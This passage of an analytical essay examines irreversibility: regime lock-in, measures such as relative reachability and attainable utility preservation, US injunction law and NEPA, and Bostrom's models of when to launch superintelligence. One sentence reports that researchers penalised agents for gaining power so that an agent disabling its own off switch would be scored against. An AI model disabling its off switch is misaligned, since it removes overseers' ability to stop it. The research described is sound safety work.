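The ruin calculation also applies to regimes that try to rule permanently. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. To last much longer, it has to keep reducing that risk. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity": leaders who are secure for ten years use the time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Suppose, to pick an arbitrary figure, that the regime has a 5% chance of falling during each of these doubling terms. It then has a 60% chance of completing ten terms (about 10,000 years) and a 36% chance of completing twenty (about 10 million years). Even that regime would probably fall eventually, but too late to help the people living under it.

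MacAskill also doubts that extinction is uniquely permanent. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. On these guesses, human extinction would have less than a one-in-four chance of leaving the region without civilisation. Bostrom is less hopeful that another such species would evolve, and says that even if one did, it might lack the qualities people have reason to value. Extinction is therefore permanent for humanity but perhaps not for civilisation, and people have to decide which they are trying to protect.

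Lock-in is not always bad. Two countries might both want a treaty that neither could ever break, and a constitution could protect free debate and let later generations amend it. Lock-in is worrying when it would stop people from discovering or correcting a mistake.

Efforts to prevent a catastrophe could produce a permanent repressive regime. If cheap biological weapons became possible, a government might watch everyone to stop anyone from making them, and MacAskill notes that the same surveillance would help it stay in power. Bostrom warns that a system strong enough to monitor the whole world could leave humanity under such a regime permanently. People who want humanity to remain able to correct its mistakes would then have to weigh the risk from the weapons against the risk from the government trying to prevent them.

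## Whether degrees of irreversibility can be measured

Defenders of special caution need to show that an extinction is more irreversible than a game of tennis, not just that people mind it more. If a measure of irreversibility could show this without assuming it, the ubiquity objection would fail, even though every act involves some permanent loss.

### The cost and time of restoration

The simplest measure of irreversibility is what it would take to undo the change, which is how Sunstein's continuum works. A broken fence takes an afternoon to mend, while a drained marsh might take twenty years and several million pounds to restore. Officials already make such estimates.

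Cost and time can give different rankings, though. A glacier might grow back over thousands of years at no expense, whereas rebuilding a burned cathedral might take only a decade but cost a lot of money. Ranking these losses by irreversibility requires deciding how much money a year of waiting is worth. Whether a loss is reversible also depends on who tries to reverse it. Pols and Romijn call a change "locally irreversible" if the people it affects cannot undo it but others could, and "universally irreversible" if even humanity as a whole could not. A village may be unable to restore a large forest that an international effort could replant, but nobody can bring back a language after its last speaker dies.

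Environmental scientists have not settled on a timescale either. Most of the 91 articles that Buhr and colleagues reviewed did not define irreversibility, but just over half gave a timescale of decades, centuries or millennia. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguished a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

Buhr and colleagues found two senses of the word behind these differences. In the relative sense, a change is irreversible on a timescale that matters to people but might reverse on a longer one. In the categorical sense, no return is possible, as with extinction. Only the relative sense comes in degrees. If nobody can restore either a beetle species or a whole rainforest, the cost of restoration is infinite for both, so it cannot be used to rank the two losses, though almost anyone would rank them.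 Even the categorical sense may depend on what people can do. Buhr and colleagues note that some technologists claim they will be able to reverse extinctions.

A single cost figure can also obscure the distinction that the economist Aviel Verbruggen drew in 2013 between revocable decisions and reversible outcomes. A minister can cancel a logging licence, but the trees already cut may take two centuries to replace. A farmer who has sold a meadow usually can't cancel the sale, although the meadow is unharmed. (These examples are not Verbruggen's.) So a government that promises to repeal a policy if it goes badly has promised only to revoke the decision, and the outcome may still be irreversible.

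### Set inclusion

The economists Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy (1984) offered a way to compare the flexibility of positions without using prices. By their definition, one position is more flexible than another if everything reachable from the second is also reachable from the first.

An imaginary railway has four stations, S, A, B and X. Trains from S go directly to each of the others. Trains from A go only to S and B, so a traveller has to take two trains to get from A to X. No train leaves X, which makes it an absorbing state.

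From S, the traveller can reach all four stations, counting S itself. From X, the traveller can reach only X. Every station reachable from X is also reachable from S, so S is more flexible than X, wherever the traveller hopes to end up. A is as flexible as S if time doesn't matter, because the traveller can still reach every station from A, but it is less flexible if there is time for only one more journey.

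This is about as neutral as a ranking can be, since it doesn't depend on what any of the stations is worth. For the same reason, it cannot rank most pairs of real choices. Suppose draining a marsh would wipe out a frog species and damming a river would wipe out a fish species. Each project leaves open an option that the other closes off, so neither set of options contains the other, and the test cannot determine which project is more irreversible. Even when the test can rank two positions, it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

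### Relative reachability

Computer scientists took up the problem because they wanted machines to avoid accidental damage. A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase in its way if its designers didn't tell it to avoid vases. Designers cannot list everything a robot should leave alone, so they looked for a general penalty on disruption. One early approach penalised a machine for making its starting state unreachable. But any irreversible act then incurs the maximum penalty, so once a robot has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

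Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, dealt with this by considering every state, not just the starting one. Reachability means whether, and how quickly, one condition of the world can still be reached from another. They scored it from 0 to 1. In a simple case like the railway, a state *n* steps away scores γⁿ, where γ is a discount for each step, and a state that is out of reach for good scores 0. Their measure is the average loss of reachability over all *N* states:

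Loss = (1/*N*) × Σ max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(current; *s*), 0)

Here R(*x*; *s*) is the reachability of state *s* from state *x*, and the baseline is whatever state the current one is compared with. Because of the "max", making one state easier to reach does not offset making another harder to reach.

With a discount of 0.9 per journey, and staying at S as the baseline, the railway gives these figures:

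| Destination | Reachability from S | Reachability from A | Reachability from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| X | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Average loss compared with staying at S | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.70 |

Moving to A makes S harder to reach by 0.1 and X by 0.09. The total is 0.19, and a quarter of that is 0.0475. Moving to X makes S harder to reach by 1 and A and B by 0.9 each. The total is 2.8, and a quarter of that is 0.70. The critic is right that both moves involve some loss, but the loss from moving to X is about fifteen times as large.

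The figure of fifteen is less reliable than the order. With a discount of 0.99 the ratio is about 150, and with 0.5 it is under 3, but moving to X is the greater loss at any discount above zero. Without discounting, the loss from moving to A disappears, while the loss from moving to X becomes 0.75. So going to X takes away destinations, while going to A only delays the traveller, like the lost afternoon of work in Sunstein's tennis example.

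Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure on small grids. In one, a simulated agent had to push a box out of its way. It could not exactly undo a push in either direction, but a box pushed to the side could still be moved, while a box pushed into the corner would stay there for good. Agents penalised only for making the baseline unreachable took the short route and put the box in the corner. Agents with the relative reachability penalty nearly always took the longer, safer route. The exact calculation needs the reachability of every state from every other. Krakovna and colleagues said this was not practical for anything much more complex than a grid, so it could not be done for a forest.

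Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea under the name "attainable utility preservation". Their penalty concerns goals instead of states:

Penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(act) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

Qᵢ is how well the agent could still do at goal *i* after acting or after doing nothing. If there is one goal for each state, and only losses count, the measure is much the same as relative reachability. Surprisingly, five random goals were enough to prevent most of the damage in the small test worlds, apparently because an act that ruins one goal tends to ruin many.

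Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses so that disabling its own off switch would count against an agent, since doing so makes it better able to pursue nearly any goal. This makes sense for controlling a machine, but it is an odd measure of irreversibility, because someone who learns to swim would get a high score despite gaining options and losing few.

### Compared with what?

All these scores depend on the baseline. Measuring from the starting state, the obvious choice, also counts changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty measured from the starting state took the dish off the belt.

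A second choice is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This avoids the sushi problem but causes another. In a different grid, a vase was about to fall off a belt, and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. After collecting the reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

Turner and colleagues therefore compared each act with doing nothing at that moment. The agent then had no reason to undo its own rescue. But if the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

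Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans concluded in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that none of these baselines was satisfactory. They discussed an agent that goes shopping and leaves the front door open, so the wind will knock over a vase. The moment-by-moment baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Researchers continued to use that baseline, as in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025). *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes alternatives, including one from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy that compares the agent with one that always hands the decision to a human.

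Climate scientists face the same choice. Buhr and colleagues quote one definition under which the climate is reversible if it can return to its initial state. Another definition compares a world that overshoots its carbon budget and then removes the excess from the air with a world that emits the same total without overshooting. Lasting warming that occurs in both worlds counts against reversibility only under the first definition.

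The choice of baseline matters for arguments about caution because a baseline of inaction can reduce the measured loss from waiting to zero. Suppose the traveller is asleep on a train to X, a station that nobody can leave. Doing nothing now leads to X, so X is the baseline, and staying asleep has a loss of zero. Getting off at A has a loss of 0.0475, because X would then be two journeys away. The measure therefore ranks staying asleep above getting off.

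Pols and Romijn use the status quo as their baseline and accept that it can't settle every case. If the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and the only way to save the antelopes is to kill the tigers, they say that irreversibility gives no reason to prefer either course. That seems right if the two losses are equal. But if one course closes off far more than the other, irreversibility can still favor the course that closes off less, and we don't have to choose a default to compare them. The formula can use each option in turn as the baseline for the other. Being at X instead of S has a loss of 0.70, while being at S instead of X has a loss of only 0.025, because X is then one journey away. The two losses are very unequal even though this comparison also counts the losses from waiting, as the critic asked for with the Alaskan oil.

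### When the objection wins

The critic's best reply is to describe the world in such detail that a state includes everything that has ever happened. A traveller who waits at S then has the history "S, S", and one who goes to A has the history "S, A". Whatever they do later, the first traveller's history will always begin with "S, S" and the second's with "S, A", so the two can never reach the same state.

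The same is true of any two different acts. They lead to disjoint sets of futures, so neither set contains the other and inclusion can't rank them. Relative reachability doesn't distinguish A from X either. Compared with waiting at S, going to A and going to X put the same histories out of reach, namely all those that begin "S, S", so the two losses are equal. On this description, spending July in Greece is as irreversible as wiping out a species, and the ubiquity objection is correct.

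A defender could try to measure degrees of irreversibility by counting the futures that remain. After one more step, the traveller at A could have any of three histories, and the traveller at X only one. But this works only if waiting at X counts as a single option. On a dead planet, the wind can still blow the dust into endless patterns, and if each pattern counts as a separate future, the dead planet has endlessly many futures.

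Engineers encountered a version of this problem independently of the critics of precaution. Lindner and colleagues explain that many real environments are chaotic, so a robot that crosses a room may eventually change the weather. If the robot's description of the world is detailed enough to include such effects, every act has an enormous impact, and a penalty on impact makes the robot do nothing. Earlier researchers had advised describing the world in broader terms. Lindner and colleagues thought this helped only partly, because a changed storm shows up in a broad description too, and because an advanced system might need a finer description to predict the effects of its acts.

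### Choosing what to leave out

Any useful ranking therefore has to leave things out. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which concerns AI agents whose users change their instructions midway, leaves the time and computing an agent has already used out of its description of the agent's state. The critic relies on these, but the paper treats them as sunk costs because they make no difference to what the agent should undo. That is a good reason when deciding whether to undo something, but someone deciding whether to start the task still has to count the time as an ordinary cost, as the forest owner did with the lost 15.

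The critic can still ask who chooses the description, because the choice can change the ranking. Suppose that X is a town with forty districts, each one journey from the others and from S, and two journeys from A. Someone who counts each district as a separate state has 43 states to average over. The loss from moving to A rises to 0.086, because the traveller would take longer to reach forty of them. The loss from moving to X falls to 0.065. Moving to A now scores as the greater loss, even though the trains are the same and a traveller who goes to X can still never leave.

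Removing the discount restores the order, since the traveller at A can still reach everything and the traveller at X cannot. But the loss from moving to X is then only 0.07, compared with 0.75 before anyone counted the districts. The apparent size of a permanent loss therefore depends on how finely people describe what is on each side of it.

Whether to count the districts separately depends on whether their differences matter to anyone. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged this when they suggested weighting each state, since people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. Such a measure captures value-relevant irreversibility, the lasting loss of access to conditions that matter by the standard of value being applied.

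That concedes something to the critic, but less than it may seem. In the four-station example with a discount of 0.9, moving to X is the greater loss unless X has more than ten elevenths of the total weight, about 91%. People could disagree widely about what the four stations are worth and still agree about which move is more irreversible, unless one of them thought that almost nothing mattered except being at X. So the ranking isn't arbitrary, even though it isn't neutral between all standards of value.

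Even the random goals depended on people's values. The test worlds contained only a few objects, such as a crate, a vase, a person and an off switch, and their designers had already decided that the crate's position was worth recording but the dust on the floor was not. A goal chosen at random from what they recorded would almost certainly involve something people care about.

Lindner and colleagues give an example of what happens when the values are wrong. An AI system that runs a chemical plant is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases. It therefore has a reason to choose the reaction that produces the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and the alternative gives off mostly oxygen. Making the penalty larger or smaller doesn't help, because it would still depend on how much the waste weighs rather than how harmful it is.

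### Classes instead of scores

Recent work on AI agents that edit files and send messages often sorts acts into a few classes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five: acts with no effect, acts after which the agent can fully restore the earlier state, acts it can compensate for at a known cost, acts that are hard to recover from, and irreversible acts. An act counts as restorable only if somebody recorded the earlier state, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen or used the changed version. Deleting a message may therefore not undo sending it, because the recipient may have already read it.

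Their experiments show that even for a computer file, much depends on the description. After an agent edited a file and a colleague worked on another paragraph, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text exactly but destroyed the colleague's work. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. The first method was the better reversal if the standard is returning to the starting state, but few people would want it. Closing a browser tab had no fixed class either, because reopening it restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

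*POLAR* (2026) scores the reversibility of an agent's acts from 0 to 1, and reduces the score when a later act can compensate for the first but not undo it. Somebody has to set the weight that determines this reduction for each type of loss. This makes the judgement easy to inspect, but the score is no more objective than the weight.

The ratings did not agree when tools were sorted into five classes. Sufi reviewed 150 tools with AI help and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the draft list, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. This is weak evidence about how often independent judges would disagree, because one co-author was approving mostly AI-proposed ratings. But Waghmare and Sufi traced the differences partly to whether an outsider might have seen the change and who would have to do the repair. These are disagreements about which effects and whose powers to count.

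## How courts separate irreparable harm from ordinary loss

A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops (or occasionally requires) an act while a lawsuit is going on. Whenever someone asks for one, an American judge has to decide whether the threatened harm could be put right later. Judges refuse many requests because the harm is not irreparable, so irreversibility does distinguish some acts from others.

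### What counts as irreparable

A judge who grants a preliminary injunction acts before knowing which side is right, so the person asking for it has to show a good deal. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, quoted the current test in a case about a fishing ban that protects right whales. The person must show:

- that they are likely to win the case
- that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
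- that the balance of hardship between the two sides favours the order
- that the order is in the public interest.

*Preliminary Injunctions as Relief for Substantial Procedural Violations of Environmental Statutes*, a law review note, explains that courts generally grant injunctions only when the ordinary legal remedy, usually money, would be inadequate. If a builder walks off a job and a café opens a month late, the owner can't get the month back, but the harm is reparable because the builder can pay her what she would have earned if she wins her case. Money would be inadequate if her neighbour were about to fell a 300-year-old oak that they both claim to own, since winning later would get her the price of the timber but not the tree.

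Most complaints about delay fail because money can make up for the loss later. In Sampson v. Murray (1974), a government employee wanted to keep her job while officials reviewed her dismissal. She could never get those months back, but the Supreme Court thought that her lost income and damaged reputation fell far short of irreparable harm. She could receive back pay if she won.

Judges therefore ask whether a later judgment could make up for a loss, not whether it could restore the past. Paying the café owner doesn't undo what happened, and deciding whether the payment makes up for the loss is a value judgement, but the law supplies the standard for it. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, Breyer (1989) wrote that which harms are relevant, and which may be irreparable, depends on the structure and purpose of the statute.

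A more damaging objection is that judges may first decide who should win and then call the harm irreparable. The legal scholar Douglas Laycock argued something like this in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1991). He found that once a plaintiff had won at trial, courts rarely refused an injunction just because money would be an adequate remedy. But he thought the requirement of irreparable harm still mattered for preliminary injunctions, when the judge could still be wrong about the case.

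### Environmental harm loses its presumption

For some years, certain appeals courts made environmental cases easier to win. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, presumed irreparable damage whenever an agency had failed to study a project's environmental effects thoroughly. It then granted an injunction except in unusual circumstances, such as when the injunction itself would cause irreparable environmental harm. In Sunstein's example, an order against using a logging road might stop foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. He suggests that these courts were in effect applying a precautionary principle about irreversible harm.

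The Supreme Court rejected automatic injunctions in Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo (1982). The Navy had been dropping ordnance into the sea during training without the permit that the water pollution law required. The trial judge told the Navy to apply for a permit but let the training continue, because he found no appreciable harm to the water and thought that stopping would seriously damage military preparedness. The Supreme Court agreed that he was entitled to weigh the harm to the water against the harm to preparedness.

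Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the presumption itself in *Amoco Production Co. v. Gambell* (1987). Two Alaska Native villages wanted to stop oil companies from exploring under the Bering Sea, relying on a statute that protects the land and wildlife rural Alaskans live on. The trial judge thought they would probably win, but refused the injunction. He found that exploration would not significantly restrict hunting and fishing, and that the government could still change or refuse the later stages. He also found that delay "may cause irreparable harm to this nation's quest for new oil resources". That finding, from a real case, is very close to Sunstein's example of the Alaskan oil.

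The Supreme Court upheld his refusal. It said that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages" and is often permanent or long-lasting, so an injunction will usually be right if such injury is likely enough. In this case, the injury was not at all probable. An injunction would also have made the companies lose about $70 million they had committed to that summer's exploration, with no chance of recovering it. A judge in the same litigation wrote in *Village of Gambell v. Hodel* that the permanent loss of this sum would be "substantial irreparable harm".

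Financial losses can therefore be irreparable in law, just as environmental ones can. The café owner's loss is reparable because a builder can pay for it, while the oil companies' loss was irreparable because nobody would compensate them. This reasoning also brings the economists' idea of a sunk cost into the law, where it supports the developers' case.

Sunstein finds the Court's remark about environmental injury too simple, and notes that the Court never explained why money is seldom adequate. He suspects the justices were recognising that some goods are not interchangeable with money. They may also have had in mind the simpler difficulty of working out how much to pay, and to whom, when a whole coast is damaged.

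Congress can take the weighing away from judges. The Endangered Species Act bans federal agencies from destroying the critical habitat of an endangered species, and in TVA v. Hill (1978) the Supreme Court held that this required an injunction against a nearly finished dam in Tennessee. The dam would have destroyed the habitat of a small fish called the snail darter. In Gambell, the Court explained that Congress had "chosen the snail darter over the dam". Permanence did not settle that case by itself either. A legislature had decided in advance how much it should count. (Congress exempted the dam the following year.)

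### Why a started project is hard to stop

Before he joined the Supreme Court, Breyer was the appeals judge in *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, where he considered what happens when people could physically undo a project but probably never would. The cases above did not address that question.

Maine wanted to build a six-berth cargo terminal on Sears Island, 940 acres of undeveloped land, with a causeway to the mainland. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of such projects before approving them. The Sierra Club sued, saying the study was inadequate. For example, the study estimated that the terminal would require clearing 50 acres of wild land, but the real figure was 124. Three federal environmental agencies broadly agreed with the club. The trial judge still refused an injunction, because workers could remove the causeway and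 restore the dredged seabed if the club won.

Breyer thought this overlooked how officials behave. Once building starts, suppliers, workers, local politicians and new residents come to depend on the project, and some will lobby to keep it. If the Sierra Club then wins, a court can order a proper study, but under NEPA it normally cannot order a different decision. By the time officials receive the study, the causeway will be nearly finished, and people are reluctant to tear down what they have built. In an earlier case about oil leases off Massachusetts, the same court had written that it is easier to influence a first choice "than to change a mind already made up".

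On this account, the harm is an added risk to the environment. Suppose a good study would have a 40% chance of saving the island before work began, but only a 10% chance once the causeway was up. Letting work start would then lower the island's chance of protection by 30 percentage points, even though the causeway could be completely removed. Sunstein thinks the argument rests on some mix of option value and the distinctiveness of a pristine place.

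Breyer also compared the causeway with an identical one built on land covered by the Alaskan statute in Gambell. That statute governs what officials may choose as well as what they must study, so a court could make them change the project. The same causeway might therefore threaten irreparable harm in Maine but not in Alaska, even if removing the stones would cost the same in both places.

Breyer offered no figures for how often agencies abandon projects halfway, and called the tendency a "fact of administrative life". The claim is plausible, but nearly every project gathers supporters, so if momentum alone justified an injunction, judges would have to stop almost anything. A project can also lose momentum for good, since a developer's lenders may leave during a long delay and never return. Breyer avoided the first problem by treating momentum as one factor among several and repeating that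 "the balance of harms may point the other way". He sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider. The judge then granted the injunction, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989).

Not all courts have followed him. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes a petition claiming that the Second Circuit, in New York, required proof of actual or threatened environmental harm before granting an injunction under NEPA, and that this requirement conflicted with the First Circuit's decisions.

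### Likely harm, not possible harm

The Supreme Court later made injunctions harder to get. In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because the sound can injure whales. The Ninth Circuit had allowed injunctions based on a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm if the plaintiffs had a strong case. The Supreme Court said such harm must be likely. It added that even if the groups had shown that harm was likely, the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed it.

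On the economists' account, a one-in-twenty chance of losing a whale population could be a good reason to hold back, but it would probably fail a rule that requires harm to be likely. A judge who applies the parts of the test in order may never consider how bad the loss would be. Courts can reasonably ration emergency orders among thousands of disputes this way, but the approach would be poorly suited to decisions about a small chance of catastrophe.

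In Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms (2010), the government had allowed farmers to plant alfalfa engineered to survive a weedkiller without first preparing a full environmental study. Organic and conventional growers feared that the engineered genes would spread into their crops. A trial judge cancelled the approval and barred nearly all new planting until the study was finished. The Supreme Court lifted the wider ban. It held that a violation of the National Environmental Policy Act creates no presumption in favour of an injunction, and that cancelling the approval was enough for the time being, because the government might have approved planting limited and isolated enough to pose the growers no real risk.

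Courts continued to grant injunctions. An Eighth Circuit opinion describes an Arkansas dispute over a construction permit in which plaintiffs sued in 2010. The trial judge found a likely threat of irreparable harm and ordered all work under the permit to "halt immediately".

### The duty to report irreversible commitments

NEPA also mentions irreversibility directly. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* give the original wording, which required an agency's environmental statement to cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that the proposed action would involve.

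The US Forest Service has used "irreversible" and "irretrievable" to mean different things. In its planning handbook, a mine that uses up an ore body is an irreversible commitment because it removes a future option. A ski resort on forest land is an irretrievable commitment. The timber that would have grown there while the resort was open is lost for good, but foresters can grow timber again if it closes. The forest owner in the economists' model faced the same two kinds of loss, and the clause requires agencies to report both.

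The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 amended the clause to cover irreversible and irretrievable commitments of "Federal resources", which seems narrower. If a federal permit lets a company clear a privately owned forest, the agency could argue that no federal resource is involved, although it must still describe the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects. The amendments also require an agency that considers doing nothing to analyse any negative environmental effects of inaction. This partly addresses Sunstein's complaint that precaution ignores the risks of inaction.

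The clause has only ever required agencies to report. An agency that admits it will permanently destroy something may still go ahead if it has considered the matter. Sunstein notes that courts have required agencies to finish the statement before making irretrievable commitments. A statement finished afterwards would be useless for the reason Breyer gave.

Judges now have less power to police the contents of an environmental impact statement. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in a case about a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. It held that the lower court had not deferred enough to the agency and had wrongly required it to study separate projects upstream and downstream of the line. Courts should accept an agency's choices about the length and detail of its statement if they fall within a "broad zone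 of reasonableness" (quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*). The White House had also recently withdrawn its own NEPA regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025). An agency that deals with irreversible commitments in a brief but reasonable passage is therefore probably safe from being overruled in court.

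The ruling also weakens the remedy Breyer relied on. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* reports that a court does not always have to cancel a project's approval while the agency corrects a flawed statement. The Court suggested that cancellation may be unnecessary unless there is reason to think a better statement might lead the agency to reject the project. If Breyer was right about momentum, that condition becomes harder to meet as construction continues.

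### When nobody is left to compensate

The injunction cases are fairly good evidence against the claim that irreversibility cannot distinguish one act from another. Judges who disagree about whales and oil still agree that a late café opening is reparable and a felled oak is not. They then weigh the harms on both sides, and the side facing irreparable harm often loses anyway, as the whales' defenders did. The cases are weaker evidence that any particular premium is justified, since judges can consistently apply an unwise rule.

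The legal test of whether a later judgment could make up for a loss also assumes that an injured party, somebody able to pay, and a court will still exist. This assumption does not fully hold even when one person dies, because relatives may receive damages but the dead person cannot. That is one reason courts readily treat a threatened death as irreparable. If humanity died out, there would be no relatives either, so AI successors would have no human being to compensate, even if they were rich and generous.

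AI succession that left people alive would be closer to the cases judges know. People with no say over the future could still receive money and comfort, and a court could reasonably ask whether these adequately compensated them for losing control. Extinction would be irreparable however good the successors were, so the irreparable-harm threshold cannot distinguish a terrible succession from an excellent one. Delay could also lead to the loss of irreplaceable lives, so the decision would depend entirely on weighing the harms on each side, and courts have no experience of weighing anything this large.

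Another advantage of a preliminary injunction is that it normally lasts until a trial, where a judge with the power to settle the matter will hear the evidence. Someone who asks humanity to delay AI succession has no trial date, so they have to explain what people would learn during the delay and who would decide when they had learned enough.

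## What waiting costs and what it buys

Postponing AI succession means asking some people to accept permanent losses. About 170,000 people die every day, and if advanced AI could have cured some of them, they die because of the delay, however good the reason for it. A postponement might also last longer than anyone intended and turn into a refusal. The critic who said that caution causes irreversible losses is right, so people have to compare those losses with what they would gain by waiting.

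Nick Bostrom has written two papers on this comparison, 23 years apart, and they seem to point in opposite directions.

### A long delay against a small risk

Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) is about what is lost when technology develops slowly. A very advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay means some of those lives never happen. Bostrom nonetheless concluded that even very long delays could be worth accepting if they lowered existential risk.

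Suppose, as a rough model, that a good future would last a billion years, with every year worth the same. Starting it a year late would lose a billionth of its value. Raising the chance of getting it by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of its value, as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose. A century's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing that future by more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

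The conclusion follows only if everyone who might ever live counts equally. It also supports a delay only if the delay lowers the risk.

### Surgery for the people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked instead how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He took a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. He counted only people who already exist, which leaves out future generations.

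He compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery, but without it the disease will be fatal. Similarly, everyone now alive will die, most of them within a few decades, unless medicine improves enormously. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

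His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

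(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on how much the medicine extends life. If superintelligence only raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The calculation also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He told one reader that 97% is the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and that this does not make such a risk acceptable.

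### How long the patient should wait

A patient may also postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available. In Bostrom's next model, research removes a fixed proportion of the risk each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. They should launch once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, *p* is about 19%. At that level of risk, another year of research would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss are equal.

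*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, including these:

| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
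| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Most worthwhile waits are short. If safety research is fast, AI soon becomes safe enough to proceed. If it is very slow, people die during the wait while safety improves little.

The model overstates the harm of short delays, though. At an annual death rate of 1/40, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die each year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than a third as many. At the real rate, and with research removing 10% of the risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so this correction matters less for a long wait than for a short one.

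Other assumptions matter just as much. With a starting risk of 50% and research that removes 1% of it a year, the best wait in the table is zero. If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, the centuries they might gain count for much less, and the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best wait returns to zero. If each extra year of life is also worth somewhat less than the one before, it becomes 4.4 years. This example seems to support Bostrom's advice not to fixate on the specific numbers.

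### If humanity's survival is what counts

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when safety is improving, proportionally, only as fast as those other dangers reduce the chance of survival.

Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the starting risk from AI is 50%, and research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. Humanity would then have the best chance of surviving if it waited about 38 years and launched the AI when the risk was just under 1%. With the same starting risk and research, the people already alive in Bostrom's model should wait about 9 years and launch at 19%. Their wait is shorter because his model counts ordinary deaths as a loss from waiting, and those deaths don't threaten humanity's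 survival.

Binder thought that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. This is worrying for anyone who expects the builders of AI to decide how long to wait.

*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* offers a simpler test: delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks, and to raise it otherwise. But the value of delay depends on how much risk it removes, as with any risky technology. Even a high risk from AI is no reason to postpone a launch if waiting would not reduce that risk.

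### A short pause near the end

Safety researchers can now study only the precursors of superintelligence. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once they have a superintelligent system, because they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, that system is five years away, and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. The yearly rate then rises to 70% for about four months, drops to 25% for another year, and falls to 5% and finally 2%. In this scenario, people should pause for 1.3 years once the system exists if the risk today is 50%, and for nearly six years if it is 99%.

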